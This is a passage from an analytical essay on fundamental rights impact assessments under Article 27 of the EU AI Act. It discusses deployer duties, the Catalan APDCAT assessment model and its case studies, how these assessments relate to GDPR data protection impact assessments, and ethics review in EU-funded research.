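One argument for the lighter duty is that the provider has already dealt with many of the risks. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by giving deployers adequate technical information.

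This leaves much for the deployer to assess. The seller of a welfare model can test whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, but it has no say in whether the city withholds payment during an investigation, how many files a caseworker must read in a day, or what happens to a complaint. Only the deployer can properly assess these circumstances, which may determine whether a wrongly flagged applicant loses an hour or a month's rent.

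The deployer needs to know what the provider found to complete its own assessment. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that may lead to risks, and the measures for human oversight. The provider must include the system's performance for specific groups and information about the training data only "when appropriate", and the provider first decides when that is. The provider also has more detailed technical documentation, including an account of the risk management, but is required to show it only to the authorities, not to its customers.

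Amsterdam could compare Smart Check's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants because it had built the model itself. A city that bought a similar model with only an overall accuracy figure in the instructions could not have calculated these rates, and might have written under element (d) that the risk of discrimination was low. Even if a provider volunteers such figures, it may have calculated them from another city's population.

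A company that changes a system substantially enough to become its new provider has a stronger claim to information than one that uses it as sold, because the original provider must normally cooperate with it. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council specified that this includes telling the new provider about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving it access for testing. An ordinary deployer has to negotiate for the same things in its contract. A national tax authority may be able to insist on them, but a small municipality that buys a standard product probably can't.

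Another amendment does help deployers, by letting them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Deployers may now do so if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A city could therefore run a purchased model on old applications and count the errors for each ethnic group itself. The law doesn't require this check, so a city can also rely on the provider's instructions without measuring the errors.

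### Preventing harm or responding to it

Element (f) covers "the measures to be taken in the case of the materialisation of those risks". Read literally, it only requires the deployer to plan what it will do after something has gone wrong. On this reading, the city would satisfy the law by promising to pay arrears and answer complaints, even if it did nothing to reduce false flags.

The history of the text supports the literal reading, because the Parliament proposed requiring a plan to mitigate harm and the final law omits this. One can also argue that prevention is mainly the provider's job under Article 9, and that element (e) already covers the deployer's oversight measures.

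But recital 96 suggests that the measures should also prevent harm. Its examples of measures to be taken if risks materialise include human oversight as well as complaint handling and redress, and it describes such arrangements as potentially instrumental in mitigating risks. Human oversight can prevent harm, for example when a caseworker overrules a false flag. It would also be odd to require an assessment before the first use if the deployer could then wait for the predicted harm to occur before acting. Some harm to rights is irreversible, as with the unannounced home visits in Amsterdam, and measures taken afterwards are of little use in such cases.

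The broader reading seems better, mainly because it fits the timing of the duty, but it is less certain that an authority could enforce it against a deployer who had followed the literal words. Mantelero's method in effect assumes prevention, since the experts rate each risk again after the team has changed the system. A deployer who does this and also plans for failures would comply on either reading.

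### Whether a high risk can be acceptable

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce the risks until it can judge the residual risk "acceptable". This is normal in product safety. People accept that a circular saw with a guard can still injure someone, because saws are useful and the remaining danger is small. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* traces the term "acceptable" to the Act's roots in product safety law. Mantelero resists applying it to rights, which is why his general rule is that high risks should not be accepted.

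Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University argues that the Act combines the risk-based approach of product safety with a version of the human rights approach, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026). She thinks this may produce a new "human rights risk-based approach", in which regulators translate public interests into the language of rights.

Some of the disagreement comes from two uses of "high risk". In the Act, "high-risk" is a legal category, and the Act expressly permits systems in it. A credit-scoring model is high-risk on the day the bank buys it, whatever the assessors later conclude about its effects. Mantelero objects to a high risk that remains at the end of the assessment.

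It also matters whether the restriction of a right would be lawful. The Charter allows the law to limit most rights if the limit is necessary, proportionate and respects the core of the right. Suppose a city will almost certainly look at the bank records of a thousand applicants a year. This interferes with their privacy, but if the interference is lawful, its high probability doesn't make it unacceptable. A high probability that the model will unlawfully discriminate is different, because the usefulness of catching fraud can't justify such discrimination. Mantelero's strict rule is hard to dispute because he counts only unlawful restrictions as harm. But the rule is difficult to apply, because he also wants the experts to rate the impact before anyone weighs the competing interests, and some of the impacts they first rate as high will turn out to be justified.

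Article 27 sets no level of risk above which a deployer must stop, so the deployer decides whether to do so until an authority intervenes. Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a system that presents a risk to fundamental rights even if it meets all the Act's requirements.

### Notification, publication and updates

Once the deployer has finished the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. For a bank's credit model, this authority is normally the financial supervisor, and for police and migration systems it is a data protection authority. The deployer doesn't have to wait for approval. It may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed an urgent use of the system without the usual checks, for example to protect public security or people's lives.

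Bodies other than the market surveillance authority may also read the documents. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, notes that market surveillance authorities that identify risks to fundamental rights must inform and cooperate with the bodies that protect those rights. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating complaints about a welfare model can also request the documents from the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its work. The authority must then obtain any missing documents from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

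The public can see summaries of some assessments. Accounts differ on this, understandably, because Article 27 mentions only the notification. Article 49 requires public authorities, and those acting on their behalf, to register their use of an Annex III system in the EU database, and Section C of Annex VIII requires them to include a summary of the assessment's findings. The 2026 amendments did not change this section. Banks and insurers don't have to register their use, so their customers won't find a summary there. Authorities register police, border and asylum systems in a non-public part of the database and leave out the summary.

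The duty applies to the first use of a system. If the deployer later "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. The law sets no interval for reviews, and a deployer that doesn't look for changes is unlikely to notice them. Amsterdam discovered the new bias in its adjusted model only by running a pilot, which Article 27 doesn't require. It is also unclear whether the deployer must notify the authority again after an update.

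In similar cases, a deployer may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider, so a city that buys a model other cities already use doesn't have to start again. But cities differ in their populations, in how they treat people whom the model flags, and in how overworked their caseworkers are. Because of these differences, the part of an assessment about a city's own process usually won't suit another city, though the part about the model may carry over well. The Act doesn't define "similar", so a hurried deployer could copy the whole assessment anyway.

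### Penalties

The AI Act's penalties are weaker for breaches of Article 27 than for breaches of Article 26, which covers the general duties of deployers. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaching any of a list of provisions. The list includes Article 26 but not Article 27.

National governments must fill the gap by setting effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, but these may be warnings or other non-monetary measures. Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A bank that skips its assessment could therefore face a large fine in one country and a warning in another, and a city might face no fine.

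There are two partial exceptions. First, Article 26 requires public authorities to register their use of a system, so a city that never registers, and thus never publishes its summary, breaches a listed provision. Second, the AI Office, part of the Commission, directly supervises certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. Under the 2026 amendments, it can impose the higher fines for a breach of any applicable provision, listed or not. But it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same company group, which will rarely be true of a city or a bank.

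### The postponement and older systems

The duty was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU published the amending law in its Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before that date. In the law's recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and guidance were late, that many national authorities were not yet in place, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

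The amendment replaced the two paragraphs of Article 27 on the template and the link to data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), so that deployers can refer to or copy the relevant parts of a DPIA. The list of deployers, the six elements and the duty to notify are the same as in 2024.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer, some perhaps permanently. If a system was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private deployers have no such deadline. According to the recitals, the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. A bank could apparently start using a credit model in 2029 without an assessment, provided that the seller first marketed it in 2026 and hasn't changed its design.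 Lenders often retrain their models on new data, so how long their exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to use. The AI Office wrote it with input from FRA. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). They therefore cover, in order, the deployer's own process, the period of use, the people affected, the risks, human oversight, and the measures for when things go wrong. After adopting the template, the Commission will also offer it as an automated online tool.

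The template comes with a draft explanatory notice, which gives guidance on which deployers must do an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The notice could clear up some uncertainty, for instance about private organisations that provide public services, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027.

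The Commission's stated aim is to simplify compliance, which fits the talk of "simplification" and "burden reduction" that Raposo recalls from when the EU amended the Act. Mantelero, however, warns against reducing the assessment to a questionnaire. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, he argues that somebody has to analyse how the particular system affects each right in its setting. A form can prompt that analysis, but people can also fill it in without doing any.

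Good evidence supports the Commission's position. The deployers FRA interviewed overlooked rights central to their own work, and some asked for a template. A set of plain questions would be a real improvement for a school that has never considered how its software affects the right to education. A small municipality is also unlikely to hire a panel of human rights lawyers, even if Mantelero might prefer that.

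His warning applies more to the answers than to the prompts. A city could fill in elements (d) and (e) by writing that its model "may disadvantage some groups" and that "a caseworker checks every case", without working out which groups, how often, or whether the caseworker ever disagrees with the model. A template could require these details and the evidence for them, but the form would then take longer to complete. An authority that receives hundreds of forms will also find it easier to check that every box is filled than to judge the answers.

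The Commission plans to test the draft. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, and participants will apply the template to one of their own systems. The AI Office may choose among the volunteers to get a balance of uses, countries, and types and sizes of organisation. The trial should show which questions people find confusing and how long the form takes. But because each participant assesses a different system, it won't show whether two teams would identify the same risks in the same system. The AI Office could find out with fairly little extra work by asking several volunteers to assess the same additional file.

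## The Catalan authority's model and the link to data protection assessments

In 2025 the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), which supervises how public bodies in Catalonia use personal data, published a version of Mantelero's method that several organisations had tried on their own AI projects. Mantelero led the work. Many of the people who worked with him were data protection officers, whom organisations appoint to oversee their compliance with the GDPR, so their cases also show how well people trained in data protection assess effects on other rights.

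APDCAT launched the model on 28 January, when it presented it to the Catalan parliament (Politecnico di Torino, *FRIA model*, 2025). *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and describes four cases covering education, staff management, healthcare and social services.

### Twenty questions and three matrices

The model turns Mantelero's scoping stage into 20 questions in four sections. The first three sections cover the system and the people it may affect, the rights and laws involved, and existing safeguards. The last covers the people and organisations to involve, the supply chain, staff training and public reporting.

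The team then rates each right with Mantelero's matrices, in the version with labels instead of numbers, before and after it chooses safeguards.

Each case went through four rounds. Someone inside the organisation, usually the data protection officer, drafted the assessment and then discussed it with a FRIA expert. Experts from all the participating organisations then discussed it as a group, and the organisation's own experts made a final review. Mantelero and colleagues report that people with suitable experience can finish a first assessment in two or three meetings of three hours each, and conclude that a FRIA need not be a heavy burden. But a small town that works alone will have neither the expert nor the group, so it may take longer or do the assessment less well.

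### Predicting which students will drop out

The education case is a platform that predicts which university students are likely to drop out, so that tutors can help them early. It draws on the records of past students, information from each student's previous school, enrolment data, results during the degree, and circumstances such as a job or a grant.

The team found four Charter rights at risk. It rated harm to human dignity as highly probable because the algorithm overlooks things that matter to some students, such as teaching adjustments they have requested. The risk to private life was constant monitoring. Universities already hold most of this information in separate places, but students lose some control over it when the platform brings it together. The risk to data protection was inaccurate profiling, and the risk of discrimination came from bias in the historical data.

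| Right | Probability, exposure | Likelihood | Gravity, effort | Severity | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | High, low | Medium | Medium, medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Private and family life | High, very high | Very high | Low, low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Protection of personal data | Medium, very high | High | Medium, medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
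| Non-discrimination | Medium, very high | High | Medium, medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The discussions changed the design. The team had originally planned to show each student's risk in green, yellow or red on several dashboards. Under the new design, only tutors see individual predictions. Teachers see figures for the whole class, so that they don't unconsciously stigmatise the weaker students, and students see no prediction at all, because a red mark might cause stress or anxiety. The team also left out health data about special educational needs and ruled out using students' messages to teachers or to each other. Staff may use the predictions only to support their decisions, following written guidance, and the university will check regularly for discriminatory profiles.

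These improvements are better evidence for the model than the labels, only one of which changed. But hiding the predictions from students has a drawback. The team noticed that the system has no information about events such as the death of a close relative, and students can't point this out if they don't know that the system has marked them as likely to leave.

The team also considered the right to education and decided that the platform didn't affect it, because nobody would lose access to a course. The team did better than the education staff FRA interviewed, none of whom mentioned that right, but its view of education is narrow. A tutor who sees a red mark might steer a student towards an easier degree. Mantelero and colleagues do count education as a benefit and accept some impact on privacy for its sake.

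When asked in the questionnaire for the most important decisions on the rights involved, the team answered "not applicable". Mantelero wants experts to base their ratings of gravity on such decisions, so the team's ratings lack the support he considers most important. The team found residual risk among the hardest things to judge because it had to imagine how safeguards would work before anyone had used them.

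### Three more cases and a problem with the matrices

In the staff management case, a company uses four machine learning models to rank employees by their suitability for a vacancy. The team rated the risks to data protection, equality and workers' right to information as low, largely because of controls the company already had. The healthcare case is a tool that predicts from medical images how cancer patients will respond to treatment. Its team proposed broader training data to reduce the risk of discrimination against patients outside Europe from very high to medium. The last case is ATENEA, a voice assistant for people over 65 who live alone. Its team reduced the risks to data protection and non-discrimination from high to medium with measures such as making voice identification optional.

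The cancer team had less success with the right to health. It assessed the risk separately for European and non-European patients, and for cancers where a follow-up examination can or can't correct the system's error. After all the safeguards, the risk was medium for European patients with a correctable error and high for the other three groups. By Mantelero's standard, a high risk is normally unacceptable, but the team didn't say whether the project should stop or be limited to the patients at medium risk.

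The ATENEA assistant may not understand people who have speech difficulties or speak Catalan or Spanish poorly. The proposed measures included training it better and restricting who could use it. The team then lowered its exposure rating because the restriction meant fewer people would be affected. But people who can't use the assistant because of how they speak are still at a disadvantage, even if they no longer count as users. The method rates exposure by the share of an identified population that is affected, which created the wrong incentive in this case.

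The matrices should at least turn the same ratings into the same result. Mantelero and colleagues let participants choose how much to write but kept the matrices the same. In the Croatian data protection authority's edition, however, the teams got different results from identical ratings.

| Ratings | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability, very high exposure | Low likelihood (ATENEA) | Medium likelihood (staff, cancer) |
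| High likelihood, medium severity | Medium risk (students) | High risk (cancer, ATENEA) |
| Medium likelihood, low severity | Low risk (students, staff) | Medium risk (cancer) |
| Low likelihood, medium severity | Low risk (staff) | Medium risk (ATENEA) |

The differences change the conclusions. If the company had converted its ratings as the cancer and ATENEA teams did, all three of its low risks would have been medium. The student platform would have started with two high risks. The differences arose after the teams had chosen their ratings, so they aren't disagreements about rights. Somebody probably misread a matrix, and none of the four rounds of review caught it.

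### The free software

Software can easily prevent this kind of mistake. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program for carrying out the assessment, which APDCAT released on 7 October 2026. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, in Catalan, Spanish or English. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives the four ratings for each and enters the safeguards. The program then recalculates the residual risk and exports a report as a PDF or Word file. APDCAT also supplies a 12-page manual and an example that users can adapt.

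The program works offline, so a team can describe a security weakness without sending it to anyone. It can't check whether a "medium" rating for gravity is sensible, and APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. Deployers covered by Article 27 will still have to submit the Commission's template once it is final, even if they have completed an assessment in the Catalan program.

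The model has spread quickly. The Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities had adopted it by June 2025, according to APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights* also lists Malta and Brazil as adopters. This suggests that regulators needed a worked method, but it isn't evidence that assessors who use the method find the right risks.

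### When an organisation needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both

All four projects involve personal data, and each team had carried out a DPIA or planned to. A DPIA overlaps with a fundamental-rights impact assessment, but the two have different legal triggers and consequences.

| | DPIA | FRIA under Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people | First use of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
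| Who must do it | The controller, whether public or private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Rights covered | All rights and freedoms in principle, mainly privacy and data protection in practice | All Charter rights |
| Authority | Data protection authority, which doesn't automatically receive the DPIA | Market surveillance authority, which the deployer must normally notify of the results |
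| High residual risk | The controller must consult the authority before it starts | No duty to consult or stop |

A city that scores welfare applicants will normally need both a DPIA and a FRIA. A supermarket chain that uses AI to sort job applications will probably need a DPIA because it systematically evaluates people, but it doesn't need a FRIA because it is a private employer.

The cancer tool probably needs only a DPIA too. Mantelero and colleagues place it under access to healthcare in Annex III, but the healthcare uses listed there are mainly deciding who is eligible for public services and triaging emergency patients. Software that helps a doctor choose a treatment is more likely to count as a medical device, which would put it outside Article 27. A hospital can still do a FRIA voluntarily, as this team did.

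Fewer systems need a FRIA but not a DPIA, because most Annex III systems use personal data. One possible example is a court that uses AI to research and interpret the law, drawing on a database of statutes and fully anonymised judgments. If the judges enter no details about the parties, there may be no personal data to trigger a DPIA. The court would still need a FRIA, since a misleading answer could harm someone's right to a fair trial.

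The last row of the table matters most when a project's risks remain high. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, a controller whose DPIA shows a high risk that it can't sufficiently reduce must consult the data protection authority before processing the data. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. Article 27 of the AI Act has no such step, so the older, narrower DPIA provides the stronger means of stopping a project.

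### How one assessment complements the other

Article 27(4) was written for organisations that need both a DPIA and a FRIA. In its original wording, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets any of the obligations in Article 27. This also applies to the separate DPIA that police must carry out under EU law. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them.

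"Complement" means that the deployer adds what is missing. A city's DPIA for a welfare model will already describe the process, the data and the applicants. It may also cover some risks, such as a leak of bank records. The city can reuse all this, but must add the risks to the rights to social assistance, equality and an effective remedy, and the harm to children whose names may not appear in the data.

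Article 26 also requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they carry out a DPIA, so a gap in those instructions will weaken both assessments.

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* by DPD en Xarxa, APDCAT's network of data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental-rights impact assessments in one document. Its opening parts serve both, and the analysis is then separate for each.

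| Part of the template | Contents | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| General description | Whether the project uses personal data or AI, whether it involves a banned practice or could affect rights, whether less intrusive methods would work, and its stage of development | Both |
| 1. Description of the project | Personal data, processing operations, the AI system and those involved | Both |
| 2. Need for an assessment | One test for a DPIA and another for a FRIA | Both |
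| 3. DPIA | Necessity and proportionality, legal basis, people's rights over their data, and security | DPIA only |
| 4. FRIA | The planning questionnaire, the matrices, and the tables for safeguards and residual risk | FRIA only |

A shared description makes the two assessments less likely to contradict each other. If the data protection officer writes that caseworkers see only a score, while the FRIA team assumes they see the reasons for it, at least one analysis will be wrong. Separate analyses are still sensible, because a good password policy, for example, doesn't make a model less discriminatory.

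The template is 64 pages long, however, with about 40 for the DPIA and five for the FRIA. A team that works through it in order will reach discrimination or the right to health only after 18 pages on data security. The team would do better to fill in the shared parts and then start both analyses at the same time.

### Whether a DPIA already covers every right

Some people would ask why the law needs a second assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR refers to the "rights and freedoms of natural persons", which the EU's data protection authorities interpreted in 2017 as mainly data protection and privacy, but also other rights such as free speech and non-discrimination. On this view, a properly conducted DPIA would already cover most of a FRIA, and a separate duty would add paperwork.

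Mantelero accepts that the GDPR has this wider scope, but he argues in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that in practice DPIAs contain little about other rights and recast them in data protection terms. Suppose a model wrongly flags a mother who has moved house several times to escape a violent partner, and the city delays her benefit. A DPIA might record this as inaccurate data and propose a correction procedure. That would be useful, but her address history may be accurate. The harm comes from what the model infers from that history and from the weeks without money. These are matters of equality and social assistance.

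Organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, so his claim is hard to check on a large sample. The available evidence mostly supports him, including the narrow focus on data protection that FRA found in its interviews. The DPIA in the Catalan template has about two pages on "risks to people", although there was less reason to expand that part because a FRIA follows.

The Catalan cancer team wrote that data protection officers can be expected to know the law on data protection and privacy, but not necessarily on other rights, and so may struggle even to identify which other rights a system affects. The education team observed that data protection officers give priority to the right that the law regulates in most detail.

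The company in the staff management case is a counterexample, because its DPIA already included a section on the rights in the EU Charter and the Spanish constitution, prepared with its legal, data and security teams. An organisation can therefore run a broad DPIA if it wants to. But this company was unusually well prepared, with internal procedures that included 144 controls recommended by the Spanish data protection authority.

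Even an ideal DPIA would leave gaps. It isn't required when a system uses no personal data, and the GDPR's list of required contents refers to risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the organisation processes. A child who goes without necessities because a parent's benefit is delayed may not be one of them. There is therefore a good case for a separate FRIA, though for a typical welfare or credit system a broader DPIA would achieve much of what an FRIA would.

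The DPIA may also help with enforcement. Mantelero and colleagues suggest that if deployers neglect the FRIA, or the authorities responsible for the AI Act don't enforce it, data protection authorities could use Article 35 of the GDPR to demand an assessment of the wider rights. They could fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing, whereas the AI Act sets no specific fine for skipping a FRIA. This would work only where personal data are involved, and the authorities would have to look beyond data protection.

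### Joint guidance and changes to the DPIA

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, is preparing guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, said in a joint opinion that the guidelines would come out later that year. Conference slides titled *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list the two impact assessments among the topics.

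In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that the Commission had decided not to wait for the AI Act to be amended before issuing guidance on how it interacts with the GDPR. *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later said that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. Deployers would benefit most from guidance on how much of a DPIA they can reuse and whether one combined document can satisfy both authorities.

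The DPIA may also change. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the Commission proposed that the EDPB prepare EU-wide lists of the processing that does and doesn't require a DPIA, to replace the national lists. It also proposed a common DPIA template and method. Deployers can fill in the description of the system once if the DPIA and FRIA forms describe it in the same way; otherwise, they will need something like the Catalan template to connect the two.

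## Ethics review and rights assessment in EU-funded research projects

The AI Act mostly does not apply to research. It exempts AI systems used only for scientific research and, more broadly, research and development work on AI, according to Politecnico di Torino's summary of a talk by Mantelero. A university can therefore develop a model for selecting welfare applications without a FRIA, but a city that later uses the model may need one.

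A university's proposal for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, must pass an ethics review. In *From Principles to Practice*, the CPDP programme entry for a conference panel they organised in May 2025, the Commission and Mantelero's university called ethics review the main way to provide safeguards in AI research. A year later, the Commission's research department issued a note by Mantelero on how to assess fundamental rights as part of that review.

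### From the application to the grant

Applicants start with a table of yes-or-no questions. It covers human embryos, human participants, human cells and tissues, personal data, animals, work outside the EU, health and the environment, AI, other issues, and possible misuse of the results. The AI questions include whether the system could discriminate against people and whether it influences human decisions. For each yes, applicants must explain how they will deal with the issue. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the form has two text boxes for these explanations, each limited to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Applicants can add an annex if they need more space.

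| Stage | When | Who does it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | With the proposal | The applicants | A description of the issues and the planned safeguards |
| Screening | During or shortly after the scientific evaluation | Ethics experts | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or a full assessment |
| Full assessment | Before the grant agreement | At least four external experts | Clearance, clearance with conditions, a request for more information, or a second assessment |
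| Checks, reviews and audits | Mostly during the project | Commission staff, independent experts or both | Corrective measures or, in severe cases, a smaller grant or none |

A proposal goes to full assessment if it raises "serious or complex" issues. In slides from 2022, the European Commission lists four general criteria. The first is that the research could violate fundamental rights or undermine EU values. The others are a risk of significant harm, widespread ethical debate about the field, and grave doubts about whether the researchers can reduce the risks. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) gives examples such as profiling people, deceiving participants in ways that may harm them, and apparently taking advantage of weak legal protection in another country.

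The experts can require the researchers to supply missing documents, appoint an independent adviser or undergo a later check, and these conditions become obligations in the grant agreement. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains that the self-assessment becomes part of the agreement too, so the applicants' own promises can also bind them. If a university promises to measure its model's errors for each ethnic group, the Commission can later check whether it did.

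The experts can't easily turn a proposal down. They can declare it ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which Fernandez-Ranada explains they should request only in exceptional cases, when they can't draw up suitable conditions. By then, the scientific evaluators have already judged the project worth funding. An expert who objects to the whole idea will probably end up writing conditions for it.

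However, the procedure leaves room for the objection. Under the 2021 guide, applicants should justify the need for this particular technology if their AI system could have negative effects on society or the environment. This is close to Mantelero's Question Zero.

### Advisers inside the project

Once the work begins, researchers can get help from an ethics mentor, an adviser or an advisory board. A mentor usually comes from the researchers' own institution, is unpaid and doesn't report to the Commission. An adviser must be external, independent and free of conflicts of interest, and must report to the Commission. A board does the same work as an adviser for projects that span more fields than one person can cover.

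A mentor probably knows the laboratory better and hears about changes sooner, but may hesitate to criticise a colleague. An adviser is freer to object, but not completely free, because the project can pay the adviser from its own budget. The adviser's duty to report to the Commission partly offsets this.

Advisers are particularly useful for AI projects because the design may change after the experts have read the proposal. If a team replaces a simple model with one that is hard to explain, an adviser who attends its meetings can raise the problem straight away. Under the 2021 guide, advisers should follow the work throughout the project and anticipate problems. Researchers must also tell the Commission about any substantial new ethics issue, which they can do only if they recognise it.

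### Why fundamental rights had a small part in the review

Ethics review developed mainly to protect people who take part in research. *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents a prototype AI tool to help social scientists with research ethics, traces the legal requirement for review in biomedicine to past abuses in experiments on humans. Reviewers therefore ask whether participants have given informed consent and can withdraw, and how their data will be stored.

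These questions are less useful when the main danger is to people outside the study. A team could train a welfare model on the records of 500 volunteers, treat them all properly, and still produce a system that wrongly flags thousands of applicants. Bernstein, Rajala and Levi (2021), in *ESR*, observed that AI research often falls outside the scope of institutional review boards in the United States because they evaluate harm to human subjects and not to society.

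The EU's older ethics categories show the same medical background. Horizon 2020, the programme before Horizon Europe, had separate headings for embryos, cells and animals, but none for AI or fundamental rights. *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021) lists "androids and cyborgs" under other issues. SHERPA, an EU-funded project on AI ethics, warned that researchers' lack of awareness and guidance could lead the EU to fund AI projects that damage human rights. Horizon Europe gives AI its own heading, but only proposals involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells go to full assessment automatically.

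Every Horizon Europe project must comply with the Charter, and under the 2021 guide, applicants should explain how they will respect fundamental rights when they develop or use AI. The guide also calls for an algorithmic or human rights impact assessment in serious or complex cases that could harm society, but its AI checklist doesn't explain how to do one. An applicant could write a paragraph about privacy and human autonomy, and the experts had no common scale for judging it. In this sense, Mantelero is right that the traditional procedure doesn't specifically focus on fundamental rights.

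### The note of May 2026

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides one questionnaire for researchers and another for the experts who review their proposals. The guidelines for researchers are about ten pages long and cover planning, scoping, risk analysis and risk management. Those for reviewers are about two pages long, which is sensible because reviewers check an assessment rather than write it.

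One annex gives examples of how AI may affect people's rights under 35 of the Charter's articles. A second annex applies the method step by step to a case study.

Researchers rate the risk to each right on four levels, from low to very high, using the four variables of Mantelero's method. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note uses no numerical scores and doesn't average the ratings across rights. This should make it easier to set conditions. If a proposal shows a high risk of discrimination and a low risk to privacy, the experts can require better tests for discrimination.

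Under their checklist, reviewers should ask for a rights assessment if the proposal lacks one. As in his earlier work, Mantelero doesn't accept a DPIA as a substitute.

According to its legal notice, the note "does not constitute official EU guidance" and can't create new obligations for the Commission or other EU funding bodies. Applicants can use a different method, or argue that their project doesn't need an assessment. But the experts who read the note can set conditions for a grant. If they ask for a rights assessment and the Commission writes this into the grant agreement, the researchers must carry it out. Many applicants will presumably do one in advance to avoid a delay.

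The note also does not replace the European Commission's draft template for Article 27, although Mantelero describes his method as aligned with the AI Act. The note is older than its date suggests. Rijo points out that, according to a footnote, the author consulted the cited websites between January and May 2024, and the note mentions neither the Digital Omnibus nor the new deadlines. This matters little for rating privacy risks, but researchers will need to look up the current deadlines elsewhere.

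### What ethics and rights add to each other

Mantelero writes that, to be acceptable, an AI system should be consistent with both the ethical values of the groups in which people will use it and the rights of the individuals it affects. One of his examples is an educational companion robot, which may convey values to the children who talk to it.

Suppose universities in three countries apply for money to develop such a robot and test it in schools. A traditional ethics review would handle the trial well. The reviewers would ask whether parents had consented, whether a child could stop taking part at any time, and who could listen to the recordings.

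A rights assessment would also cover an issue that is easy to miss, which is whether parents could still have their children taught in line with their own religious, philosophical and pedagogical convictions, as Article 14 of the Charter protects. A mother might agree to the recordings but have no practical way to find out what the robot tells her son about religion or family life. She isn't a participant in the trial. The problem would be greatest after the trial, if schools bought the robot and used it every day.

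Suppose the team solves this, so that parents can inspect and change the content, the recordings are secure, and the robot works equally well for all the children. A rights assessment might then find only low risks. An ethics expert could still ask whether it's good for a lonely six-year-old to have a machine as a friend. The child may grow attached to the robot and spend less time with classmates, and teachers may feel that comforting a child is a job for a person. A lawyer could try to bring these concerns under the rights of the child, but would probably find few court decisions to rely on. The 2021 guide, however, explicitly tells applicants that AI systems shouldn't create attachment.

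Ethics review and rights assessment also treat benefits differently. Under the 2021 guide, researchers who work with human participants should maximise benefits and minimise harm, so an ethics panel may accept some distress to participants to gain valuable knowledge. In his talk, Mantelero said that no competing interest can override fundamental rights in a FRIA, which fits his rule that interests are balanced only after the risk is rated. If the robot understands children with speech impairments poorly, the team shouldn't lower its rating of the discrimination risk because most other children learn faster with the robot.

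Ethics review and rights assessment could compete for reviewers' time. CORDIS's *Challenges and Innovative Changes in Research Ethics Reviews*, a progress report on the EU-funded CHANGER project, concludes that legal obligations already shape the work of ethics committees too much, at the expense of ethical reasoning. A rights assessment might make this worse by adding another legal questionnaire. An expert with an afternoon to read a proposal may find it easier to check the ratings for each right than to think through ethical questions, such as how an AI system might affect lonely children.

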